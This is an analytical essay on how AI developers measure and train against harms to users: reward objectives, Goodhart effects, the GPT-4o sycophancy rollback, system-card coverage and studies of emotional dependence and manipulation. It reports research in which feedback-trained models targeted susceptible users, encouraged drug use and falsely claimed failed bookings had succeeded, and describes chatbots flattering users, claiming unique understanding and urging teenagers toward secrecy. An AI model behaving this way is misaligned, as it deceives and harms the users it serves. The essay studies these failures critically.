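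These advantages weaken as a benchmark ages. Stanford AIMS marks all three of its test sets as saturated, which generally means the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. Real attackers also adapt, unlike a fixed list of prompts. Ghosh and colleagues describe an early experiment in which an automated tool raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of improvement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate, but safety fell in every model tested with jailbreaks.

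A benchmark also compares models only on the harms it measures. Li and colleagues ranked twelve models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents, systems that can take actions such as sending email. Agreement among the four rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), which is no better than chance. Some disagreement is expected because the benchmarks covered three different kinds of risk, and twelve models is a small sample. Still, a buyer who chose the top model on one of these benchmarks would have little reason to think it was safer on the others, let alone on a harm that none of them measured.

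## How measured harms steer training and release decisions

Benchmark scores and classifier labels start to affect users when a company uses them to train models or decide which to release. Both uses are limited to harms that someone has measured. During training, engineers can subtract a harm score from the model's reward, which teaches the model to produce less of that harm. Before launch, managers can set a release gate and hold back any model whose measured harm is too high.

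### An objective with a missing term

A simple training objective is user approval minus the weighted rates of the measured harms:

J = A − Σₖ λₖ vₖ

Here A is the share of replies that users approve of, vₖ is the share that violate policy k, and λₖ is the weight the company gives to that violation. Suppose a company is choosing between two versions of a companion chatbot. It sets λₖ to 5 for every listed policy, and none of those policies covers emotional dependence.

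| | Version X | Version Y |
|---|---|---|
| User approval | 74% | 70% |
| Replies that violate a listed policy | 1% | 1% |
| Replies that encourage dependence | 9% | 3% |
| Objective as written | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Objective if dependence also had a weight of 1 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The company picks version X, which encourages dependence three times as often. A heavier penalty for listed violations would not change the choice, because both versions produce them equally often. Adding a penalty for dependence with weight μ would make X's lead 0.04 − 0.06μ, so the company would choose Y once μ is above about 0.67. At that weight, the company would be willing to give up two approvals to prevent three replies that encourage dependence.

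A release gate requiring listed violations to stay below 2% would not help either, because both versions would pass. For the harms it covers, though, a gate is stricter than a penalty. With a penalty weight of 5, five extra points of approval offset one extra point of violations, but a model that exceeds the gate's limit fails regardless of its approval.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. In practice, the score combines several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The choice of signals and their weights shape how the model behaves.

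### What optimization does to an unmeasured harm

The example compares two finished models, but training on approval can also turn a model like Y into one like X. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control, which is now called Goodhart's law. User approval may be a decent sign that a chatbot serves people well, until engineers train the chatbot to maximize approval. Training then favors anything that raises approval, including flattery.

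*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal way to track this. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from people's preferences between replies.) Let g(x, y) be 1 if reply y to prompt x shows some unwanted behavior and 0 if it does not, let r be the reward, and let β be the strength of the optimization. In the standard form of this training, the best achievable model gives each reply a probability of:

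π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y))

where π₀ is the model before training. For any one prompt, differentiating the average of g with respect to β gives:

dE[g]/dβ = Cov(g, r)

When replies with the unwanted behavior tend to have higher rewards, the covariance is positive and the behavior becomes more common as β rises, even if nobody intended it. Suppose 3% of the original model's replies encourage dependence, and each earns a reward δ higher than the rest. The share reaches 9% when β × δ is about 1.16. If the company had a label for dependence, it could subtract a penalty larger than δ from the rewards of those replies, and the same training would make them rarer.

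Developers can also optimize for reward after training, by generating several replies and keeping the one with the highest reward. If 3% of generated replies encourage dependence and those replies always score highest, keeping the best of 3 raises their share to 8.7%, and keeping the best of 16 raises it to 38.6%.

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled a related problem in which a worker divides effort among several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. If working harder on one task makes it harder to work on the others, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. An employer who cares about the unmeasured tasks may therefore do better with a smaller bonus or a fixed wage.

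The comparison fits the people who build a language model better than it fits the model, which has no working hours to divide among tasks. Engineers who must lower violation rates in twelve categories will probably spend their time on those twelve. Still, Holmström and Milgrom's remedy also applies to the model. A company that cannot yet measure dependence can optimize less strongly for approval by choosing a smaller β.

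### Training on users' reactions

One early experiment found the predicted effect in simulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small Meta model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in therapy-style chats, travel booking, advice on risky behavior, and political questions. The model had already been safety-trained and at first behaved acceptably in nearly all cases. Within a few rounds, it encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement. When its booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had gone through, because admitting the error tended to bring a thumbs-down.

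In the therapy setting, the researchers also tried making only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful replies. The model learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else. An average over all users would largely hide this, because the overall rate of harmful replies would be only 2% if every reply to gameable users were harmful and no others were.

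Scores on published benchmarks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity often stayed about the same, and when only 2% of users were gameable, the difference disappeared. Williams and colleagues then added ordinary safety examples to the training data, and in some runs these made up as much as 75% of it. This improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful replies in the therapy setting.

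They also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting this stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts something close to this, since removing the reward for one tactic led to more of another that the filter missed.

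It is less clear that a narrow definition of harm caused the benchmark failures. Encouraging drug use would count as harmful under almost any taxonomy, and a language model judging the therapy chats could identify most of the bad replies. The benchmarks failed mainly because their prompts did not resemble the situations in which the model had learned to misbehave. The users were simulated, the conversations lasted one or two turns, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble.

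*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes training with real users. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Meta developed 15 versions of a model for its social chatbots, optimizing them mainly for engagement. After launch, it tested new versions on live traffic for a week at a time. Version 11 raised "engagement depth," the average engagement among people who used the chatbot, by 18.2% over the previous version.

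Meta handled safety separately. It added safety examples to the training data, ran classifiers that rejected unsafe prompts and replies, and released a model only if it passed automated tests and a red-team review. The safety standards came from Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model. The paper's eleven most important response measures include emoji use, positive sentiment, preachy tone and mistaken refusals, but not dependence. If a user stopped seeing friends in order to chat every evening, engagement depth would go up and the test would count that as success. A one-week test would also be too short to detect most dependence.

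Version 12 illustrates Goodhart's law. Meta's reward model, trained to predict which replies people would find more engaging, scored its replies above its predecessor's on 70.7% of user prompts, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. But engagement depth fell by 2.9%, and emoji use had risen sharply. Meta then decided to keep this share below 65%, and ideally near 60%. The cap amounts to Holmström and Milgrom's smaller bonus, although Meta adopted it to protect engagement.

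Meta could see the problem because it measured engagement separately from the reward model's predictions. Without a separate measure of dependence, it would have had no comparable warning if dependence had increased. The engagement figures don't show that dependence increased, since people may spend longer with a chatbot because it has become more enjoyable to talk to.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes a partial solution. Its reward model predicts several kinds of user behavior over different lengths of time, rather than one positive reaction. Developers can see which behavior is driving the reward, and reward some behaviors while penalizing others. The method could include signs of dependence, but only if someone chose and defined them in advance.

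### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI ran into the problem with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It began releasing an update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

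In its longer account on May 2, OpenAI gave an early assessment of the cause. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In the objective, the update gave more weight to A without adding a penalty for flattery.

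The review before launch had several parts, and none of them stopped the update:

| Check | What it found | Effect on the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of capability and behavior | Generally good results | Supported it |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Supported it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behavior was "slightly" off | OpenAI overruled them |
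| Safety tests able to block a launch | Mostly covered "direct harms performed by a malicious user" | Did not block it |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the deployment process | None |
| Research on emotional reliance | Not yet part of the deployment process | None |

OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no test produced a result on sycophancy that could affect the launch. Writing a harm into a policy is therefore not enough to get it measured. The tests that could block the launch implicitly defined harm as involving a user with bad intentions, which left out users in distress.

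Teams can notice problems that their definitions of harm omit. OpenAI's expert testers were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, but some of them noticed that something was wrong. OpenAI chose to rely on the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

The company promised to add sycophancy tests and to consider blocking a launch over behavioral problems, such as deception or personality issues, even when the only evidence was a rough proxy or testers' judgment. That commitment is important because emotional harms will often be hard to measure precisely, and a company that waits for a perfect metric may release several models in the meantime.

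### The October 2025 scores

Five months later, ChatGPT's scores rose sharply on the new tests for emotional reliance and mental health, after an update that OpenAI had worked on with more than 170 mental health experts. The mental health test covers delusions, psychosis and mania. The scores below are the share of responses that a grading model found to comply with company policy. The last column is calculated from those scores.

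| Test set | August model | October model | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 0.507 | 0.976 | −95% |
| Mental health (new) | 0.273 | 0.926 | −90% |
| Sexual/exploitative | 0.785 | 0.910 | −58% |
| Self-harm/intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | −47% |
| Harassment/threatening | 0.653 | 0.706 | −15% |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 | +12% |
| Average of all 11 older sets | 0.810 | 0.864 | −29% |

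The two new categories improved greatly, as one would expect if teams improve what they measure. Low starting scores alone do not explain these gains, because harassment also started low and its failure rate fell by only 15%. But OpenAI had aimed this update at distress, and that decision may have led to both the new tests and the better behavior.

OpenAI built the test sets from cases where its existing models were giving poor responses. The scores are therefore useful for checking whether known faults have gone away, but they do not prove that ChatGPT harmed fewer people. A new model can fix those faults and still have others that the old model's failures could not reveal. OpenAI also estimated that the update reduced responses that fell short of its desired behavior by 65% to 80% overall, a smaller improvement than on the two new sets.

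A reply could also follow every rule on emotional reliance and still leave a lonely user more attached to the chatbot. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of a later OpenAI system card, Mowshowitz objects that the company's mental health tests check whether the model violated the policy, when the important question is whether the response helped the user. OpenAI's estimates of how often signs of dependence appear in real chats come closer to measuring the harm itself, but they are also based on classifying messages.

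The next release showed that test sets and real use can diverge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compared results from its usual tests with measurements from live trials. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the test set for emotional reliance, but OpenAI found with high statistical confidence that it did better in live use. The test conversations approximated a worst case because they were typically very long and included bad replies from past models. A model can evidently get worse at recovering from such conversations while having fewer problems in ordinary ones. The opposite could presumably happen too, and then a rising test score would be falsely reassuring.

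### Which harms the current system cards cover

OpenAI has since made emotional reliance a regular part of its testing. It published its first dedicated tests for users under 18 in an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, has six such tests. The table below compares them with the coverage in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month.

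| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI research ability, misalignment |
| Misuse by the user | Violence, jailbreaks, harmful tasks for agents | Weapons, illegal substances, surveillance, influence operations |
| Effects on the user | Mental health, emotional reliance, self-harm | User wellbeing, including mental health |
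| Minors | Sexual content, emotional reliance, self-harm, eating disorders, gore, age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | Child safety |
| Deceiving the user | False reports of completed work, hidden tool failures | – |

The last row lists only OpenAI's tests because the summary of Anthropic's card does not have a matching category. In a separate post about wellbeing, Anthropic focuses on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy. Anthropic's tests for influence operations concern users who want help manipulating other people, so these tests would not show whether the model manipulates its own user.

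To test for emotional reliance, OpenAI now has a second language model play the user through an extended conversation, and it checks every reply instead of only the last. This addresses some weaknesses of single-turn benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. Under OpenAI's rules, which the card also sets out, the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age, or present itself to minors as a substitute for real-world relationships.

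Those rules would cover the six replies in which the made-up companion chatbot told a 15-year-old that only it understood them. They apply less clearly to its three requests for secrecy, though OpenAI trains the model to encourage struggling teenagers to talk to parents and other trusted adults. A grader that checked only for dependence might pass a request to keep the chats private.

Google sets child safety thresholds that a model must meet before launch, and its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro reported that the model had met them. Google had also added harmful manipulation to its framework for severe risks that September. But the framework covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behavior on a scale that causes severe harm, and harm to one isolated teenager would not reach that threshold.

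### Whether a bad result blocks a release

The clearest deployment requirements concern catastrophic risks and models that act outside their instructions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had to go through "a blocking alignment evaluation process" before the company's staff could use it widely. The company had concluded that the model might be capable of serious cyberattacks, and it paused internal work that did not meet its new security rules. For emotional reliance, OpenAI reports improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no minimum score the model had to reach.

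Companies have released models with worse results on harms to users. OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 Instant although it did slightly worse than the October model on emotional reliance and mental health, and promised to keep investigating. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) later compared several models in simulated conversations with difficult users:

| Share of replies that comply with policy | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
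|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.985 | 0.820 | 0.991 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.985 | 0.915 | 0.953 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.868 | 0.856 |

GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 Thinking in all three categories, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower still on self-harm. The test conversations are deliberately hard, but the drops are more than slight. Including a harm in the standard tests therefore does not guarantee steady improvement.

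In the same card, OpenAI forecasts how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break each policy in real use by having it write new final replies to past ChatGPT conversations. The forecast for prohibited sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI judged that the model still met its "safety bar" because the absolute rate was low. This kind of argument is reasonable, but readers cannot check it without knowing where the bar is.

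Anthropic has made similar decisions. Claude Fable 5 responded worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the claude.ai system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) and planned to fix the training in later models. The change protects people who use claude.ai, but not necessarily people who use another company's companion app built on the model, because that company normally writes its own system prompt. Results for the next version, Fable 5.1, were mixed, and Anthropic again found that safety instructions on claude.ai improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

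A rule that blocked every model with a lower score than its predecessor in any category would be unworkable. If a new model were as safe as the old one in 13 categories, and chance alone decided whether each score rose or fell, the probability that no score fell would be 1 in 8,192. A fixed minimum for each category would be more practical, and publishing it would let outsiders see whether a poor score on emotional reliance could stop a launch.

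Companies may have stopped launches because a model did badly on emotional reliance, without anyone outside knowing. They publish system cards for models they release, so if a candidate went back for more training, the public would normally see only the improved version.

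## Emotional dependence

OpenAI now tests its models for emotional reliance, but the results mean little without a clear definition of dependence. A reasonable working definition is reliance on an AI for emotional support that impairs the user's functioning or displaces other relationships. Both effects happen mostly outside the chat, so researchers usually measure something easier to observe, such as affectionate messages or distress when the chatbot is unavailable.

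### What different definitions count

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured emotional dependence with a questionnaire that covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. OpenAI's October 2025 definition is instead based on signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

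*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li et al., 2026) accepts that people can turn to an AI for comfort without a problem, and calls this overreliance only when it becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) measured displacement more directly, by asking Character.AI users how much time they spent with other people in person.

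In everyday use, "dependence" has yet another meaning. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent, but their scores on existing scales did not indicate dependence. Participants described dependence as constant use, a desire for efficiency and handing tasks over to the chatbot, and they worried about losing skills. Even those who called themselves dependent made little use of chatbots to manage their feelings, with a median answer of 2 out of 5. Asking people whether they depend on AI may therefore mostly identify those who depend on it for work or study.

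| Definition | What counts | Evidence | A case it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Distress at separation; feeling a need for the chatbot | Questionnaire | Someone who has dropped their friends and feels fine about it |
| OpenAI | Exclusive attachment at the expense of the rest of life | Messages to ChatGPT | Someone who never mentions what they have given up |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing reliance | Messages in donated chats | Someone who keeps trying to quit but doesn't tell the chatbot |
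| Zhang and colleagues | Less time with people in person | Two surveys | Someone who sees people as often as before but can't cope without the chatbot |
| Participants in Milton and colleagues | Constant use and delegation | Self-description | Someone who uses it rarely but only when desperate |

All five definitions concern the user. The made-up case of a chatbot telling a 15-year-old that it alone understood them would not meet any of these definitions until the teenager said or did something in response. If the teenager replied that nobody else understood them, Nguyen and colleagues would probably record a claim of exclusivity. If the teenager quietly stopped seeing friends, only the survey would be likely to detect it.

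Heavy use alone does not amount to dependence. A novelist might draft dialogue with a chatbot for three hours a day and feel only mild annoyance when the service goes down. Someone else might use it for 15 minutes a night, be unable to sleep without it and no longer return friends' calls. A time limit would flag the novelist and miss the other person. Fang and colleagues cite evidence from video games, where intensely involved players had better outcomes than lonely people who played more casually. Time is still a useful warning sign, since frequency of use correlated with self-described dependence at 0.53 in Milton and colleagues' survey.

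### The OpenAI–MIT studies

Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week randomized trial with 981 adults. They asked each participant to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished the trial lonelier and more dependent, and socialized less. But participants chose how much time to spend, so people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked for longer. Loneliness at the start also strongly predicted loneliness at the end, with a coefficient of 0.88.

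The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are better evidence of cause and effect. At equal daily use, people with either voice version were less dependent than people who used text. People who discussed personal topics became slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with a steeper rise in dependence. A classifier that treats talk about feelings as the main warning sign might therefore be poor at detecting dependence.

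Even these comparisons are only partly experimental, because "at equal daily use" involves a statistical adjustment. People using the expressive voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for people using text. If the voice itself led people to talk longer, adjusting for time removes part of its effect.

The trial had no group that went without a chatbot. Average loneliness and socializing with other people fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The trial can therefore help developers choose between two designs of ChatGPT, but it cannot establish whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it.

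The study is also weak evidence about the users who raise the most concern. The average participant was about 40 and used the chatbot for 5.32 minutes a day. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes, so the sample included no one like a teenager who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every night. Average dependence after the first week was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

In a companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang and colleagues examined ordinary use by running automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and surveying more than 4,000 users. Emotional conversations were uncommon, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of them.

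Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used the service intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and those who used it more intensively at the follow-up spent less time with others in person (a standardized coefficient of −0.17). Less time in person was associated with lower wellbeing. Multiplying these two associations gives an indirect association between intensive use and wellbeing of about −0.02, which is statistically significant but very small.

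The study adjusted for wellbeing at the start, so it does more than show that unhappy people use companions. But it measured chatbot use, time spent with people in person and final wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so it cannot establish which changed first. For example, someone whose friends had moved away might see fewer people and then turn to a chatbot. Also, 63% of participants did not complete the follow-up survey, which could bias the results in either direction if those who dropped out were doing unusually well or badly.

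A better trial would randomly assign people to chatbots that differ in one possibly harmful behavior, such as claiming a unique bond with the user, and measure the participants' friendships and daily functioning for several months. Another could ask some heavy users to cut back and compare them with heavy users who don't. Either trial would be hard to justify with vulnerable children, so the evidence about the 15-year-old will probably remain indirect.

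### How many people show signs of it

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of over 800 million people, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. If ChatGPT now has a billion weekly users, that number would be 1.5 million, assuming the rate has not changed since OpenAI updated its models.

The rate is more uncertain than the number of users. Because these signs are so rare, a small error in the classifier can greatly change the total. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 unaffected users, about two-thirds of the 0.15% would be false alarms. It could also miss people who are dependent but never express attachment. The rate also depends on whether users or messages are counted. OpenAI found these signs in 0.03% of messages, a fifth of the rate for users.

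The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a panel of experts wrote for governments, also describes the problem as affecting a minority. It says that companion apps have tens of millions of users, and that a small share show patterns of increased loneliness and reduced social contact.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest, rating attachment and reliance separately from none to severe.

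| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | A comfortable bond, with independent self-worth | A strong bond that substitutes for relationships ("you understand me better than anyone") | The user's identity is tied to the AI ("I don't know who I am without you") |
| Reliance and dependency | Habitual checking, but normal functioning | Trouble functioning without the AI; distress when it is unavailable | Unable to function without the AI, with no other support |

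The researchers found at least 4,150 conversations with moderate or severe attachment, or 0.28% of the sample, and at least 3,850 with moderate or severe reliance. These figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because one person can have many conversations and the two companies used different thresholds.

The grading is useful because it separates a pleasant routine from a loss of functioning, but it is less precise than it may sound. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a grader that always answered "mild" would meet it in every case that was not severe. The model also graded each conversation in isolation, so its grades could not reflect whether a user had come back every night for a month.

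In this study, Sharma and colleagues count disempowerment as harm and treat attachment and reliance as "amplifying factors" for it, not as harms themselves. They consider a person disempowered if they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. Someone who has given up their friends for a chatbot but has accurate beliefs and does not regret the choice would not count as disempowered. The researchers did find that signs of disempowerment became more common as attachment and reliance became more severe.

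The most common severe form of disempowerment risk was severe potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In some of these, the chatbot repeatedly confirmed a user's belief that they were the target of a conspiracy. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe risk, at about 8%, compared with under 1% for software development.

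### How users rated the conversations

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and this held for all three forms. Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but below average when they had acted against their values, often because they regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted.

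A company that trained on these ratings could therefore reward some of the behavior it should discourage, as OpenAI did with flattery in its GPT-4o update. But people who rate conversations may not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. The ratings also concern disempowerment rather than dependence, so they don't establish that users prefer chatbots that make them dependent.

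Sharma and colleagues ran a more direct test on a preference model, a kind of reward model. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each and selected the ones the preference model scored highest. Stronger selection did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. In the earlier formula for training on a reward, this means the covariance between the reward and the unwanted behavior was close to zero. Training the model to be helpful, honest and harmless had produced neither a strong preference for disempowerment nor a penalty against it.

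### ImpactBench: testing the chatbot's side

Another approach is to leave the user's state aside and test for chatbot behavior that could plausibly encourage dependence. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, do this with 15 criteria for emotional dependence, as part of a larger suite of 809. Three describe good behavior: encouraging healthy coping, being clear about the limits of an AI, and giving emotional support without fostering dependence. The other 12 describe bad behavior, including:

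- expressing love or longing, or claiming feelings about the user
- claiming to understand the user uniquely
- undermining the user's other relationships
- asking for personal secrets
- encouraging secrecy from parents
- using pet names
- trying to draw the user back into conversation

The hypothetical companion chatbot would fail two of these criteria, one for its six claims of unique understanding and the other for its three requests for secrecy, even if the 15-year-old never became dependent.

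For each criterion, a language model writes three scenarios, each with one version for an adult user and one for a user aged 13 to 17. A second model plays the user for up to six turns. It has a hidden goal of provoking a failure and instructions to apply pressure at particular points, but it adapts its wording to the chatbot's replies. A third model reads the whole conversation and decides whether the behavior described in the criterion occurred. The chatbot passes if it showed a good behavior or avoided a bad one.

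Ten chatbots passed the three positive criteria in 62.8% of conversations but the 12 negative ones in 35.0%. The results for five of them are below.

| Model | Shows good behavior | Avoids bad behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67% | 50% |
| Grok 4.6 | 50% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 6% |

DeepSeek's model did as well as Gemini on the positive criteria but far worse on the negative ones, so a company that tested only for supportive behavior would miss the difference. A model can also show both positive and negative behavior in the same conversation. When a simulated user felt that their sister had not listened to them, Gemini acknowledged that it lacked human empathy, but under pressure it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

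On the positive criteria, chatbots passed in 66.7% of conversations with adults and 58.9% of those with teenagers. Each age group had only 90 conversations, so the difference is 60 passes against 53. The biggest drop was in giving support without fostering dependence, where the difference of 20 percentage points amounts to six conversations out of 30. On the negative criteria, the difference between the age groups was small enough to be due to chance. The results do not establish that chatbots treat teenagers worse, but they also provide no evidence that chatbots are much more careful with them.

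These are stress tests, so a 35% pass rate does not mean ordinary users encounter the bad behavior 65% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 played the simulated user in every test, including its own, which could have affected its top score. Some outside experts who reviewed parts of the wider suite questioned whether feeling intimacy with an AI is always harmful.

### Detecting dependence in users' messages

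Nguyen and colleagues built their Taxonomy of Relational Risks to analyze users' messages in real conversations. It lists 14 behaviors related to overreliance and, separately, 35 possible harms, so researchers can check whether reliance and harm occur together instead of assuming they do.

They applied the taxonomy to 114 chats donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, after removing chats that were only role-play. They found at least one overreliance behavior in 63.2% of the chats and 9.8% of users' messages, and a harm in 12 chats (10.5%).

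The 63.2% figure depends heavily on which behaviors are on the list. The two most common were sharing details of one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, which together made up 62% of all instances. Many people would call this ordinary use of a companion app. Clearer warning signs were much rarer. Claims that only the AI could meet the user's needs and statements that the user had less need to talk to other people appeared in five chats each, and one person described failing to stop.

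The two lists also overlap, since they include "dependency" and "attachment" as harms and emotional dependence on the AI as a behavior. Some of the link between the lists therefore follows from the definitions. Most of the other harms were negative emotions, which can be mild. One user became upset because Replika asked for his name just after he had told it about his wife's affair.

To test whether software could find the 14 behaviors, the researchers asked three openly available language models a separate yes-or-no question about each one, with up to five messages on either side for context. For 12 of the 14, at least one combination of model and prompt met their standard, which included an F1 score of at least 0.70 out of 1. No model found any cases of the other two, which were having less need for other people and compulsively returning to the chatbot. These are probably the two behaviors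 closest to displacement and loss of control, but the test included only six examples of the two combined, so it is weak evidence on whether a better detector is possible.

The 12 successes would look worse in real use. The researchers tested each detector on one positive message for every four negative ones, but real positives can be much rarer. For example, claims of exclusivity occurred in only 16 of 12,726 user messages. Suppose a detector finds 95% of such claims and wrongly flags 1% of other messages. In the test, 96% of its flags would be correct. In the full set of chats, it would find about 15 real cases and raise about 127 false alarms, so about one flag in nine would be correct.

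### When attachment is not an illness

Critics of these definitions have a good case that strong feelings for a chatbot are not always a problem. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which companions reduced loneliness or helped people feel heard. One user in Nguyen and colleagues' data told a chatbot that it had helped keep them alive. For someone with no friends or family nearby, the alternative to a chatbot may be nobody. In Sharma and colleagues' data, about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance involved users whose other support had collapsed. The study cannot show whether reliance on Claude contributed to that collapse or followed from it.

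Distress at losing access is an especially ambiguous sign of unhealthy dependence. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. A scale with questions about separation would count this as dependence, but people also grieve when a close friend moves away, and that doesn't mean the friendship was unhealthy. Grief is better evidence of a problem if the person was neglecting work or relationships before the loss.

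Attempts to prevent dependence can cause distress too. In one of the donated chats, a chatbot encouraged a user to see a therapist. She replied that she could not afford one and was beginning to hate herself. A grader checking whether the chatbot had pointed her toward human help would probably have passed the chatbot's response. An abrupt refusal could be worse for someone who has just disclosed something painful, because it may feel like another rejection.

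Milton and colleagues warn that borrowing definitions from addiction medicine risks treating normal behavior as a disorder. Nguyen and colleagues share this concern and recommend responding in proportion to the evidence. If a user repeatedly lets the chatbot make personal decisions, the chatbot could first ask what the user thinks. Restricting access would require much stronger evidence than an automated flag. With a detector whose flags are right one time in nine, even a gentle warning after every flag would interrupt about eight ordinary messages for each one that warranted it.

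## Manipulation of users

A companion chatbot can keep someone talking by being good company or by making them feel guilty about leaving. The user may spend the same number of hours on it either way, but most people would call only the second approach manipulative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behavior. Manipulation is the part of persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion gives people evidence they can examine and reject.

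The word "deliberately" in a definition of manipulation is hard to apply to software because a reader can't find an intention in a transcript. Testers instead look for particular tactics that a reader can find, such as a false deadline.

### Process and outcome

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning, and they count it as harm even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt changes what the person believes or does and leaves them worse off. A test's results on the made-up cases below would vary greatly depending on what it counts.

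| What the chatbot does | Manipulative tactic? | Changed belief or behavior? | Damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurately lists a drug's side effects, and the user switches to a better one | No | Yes | No |
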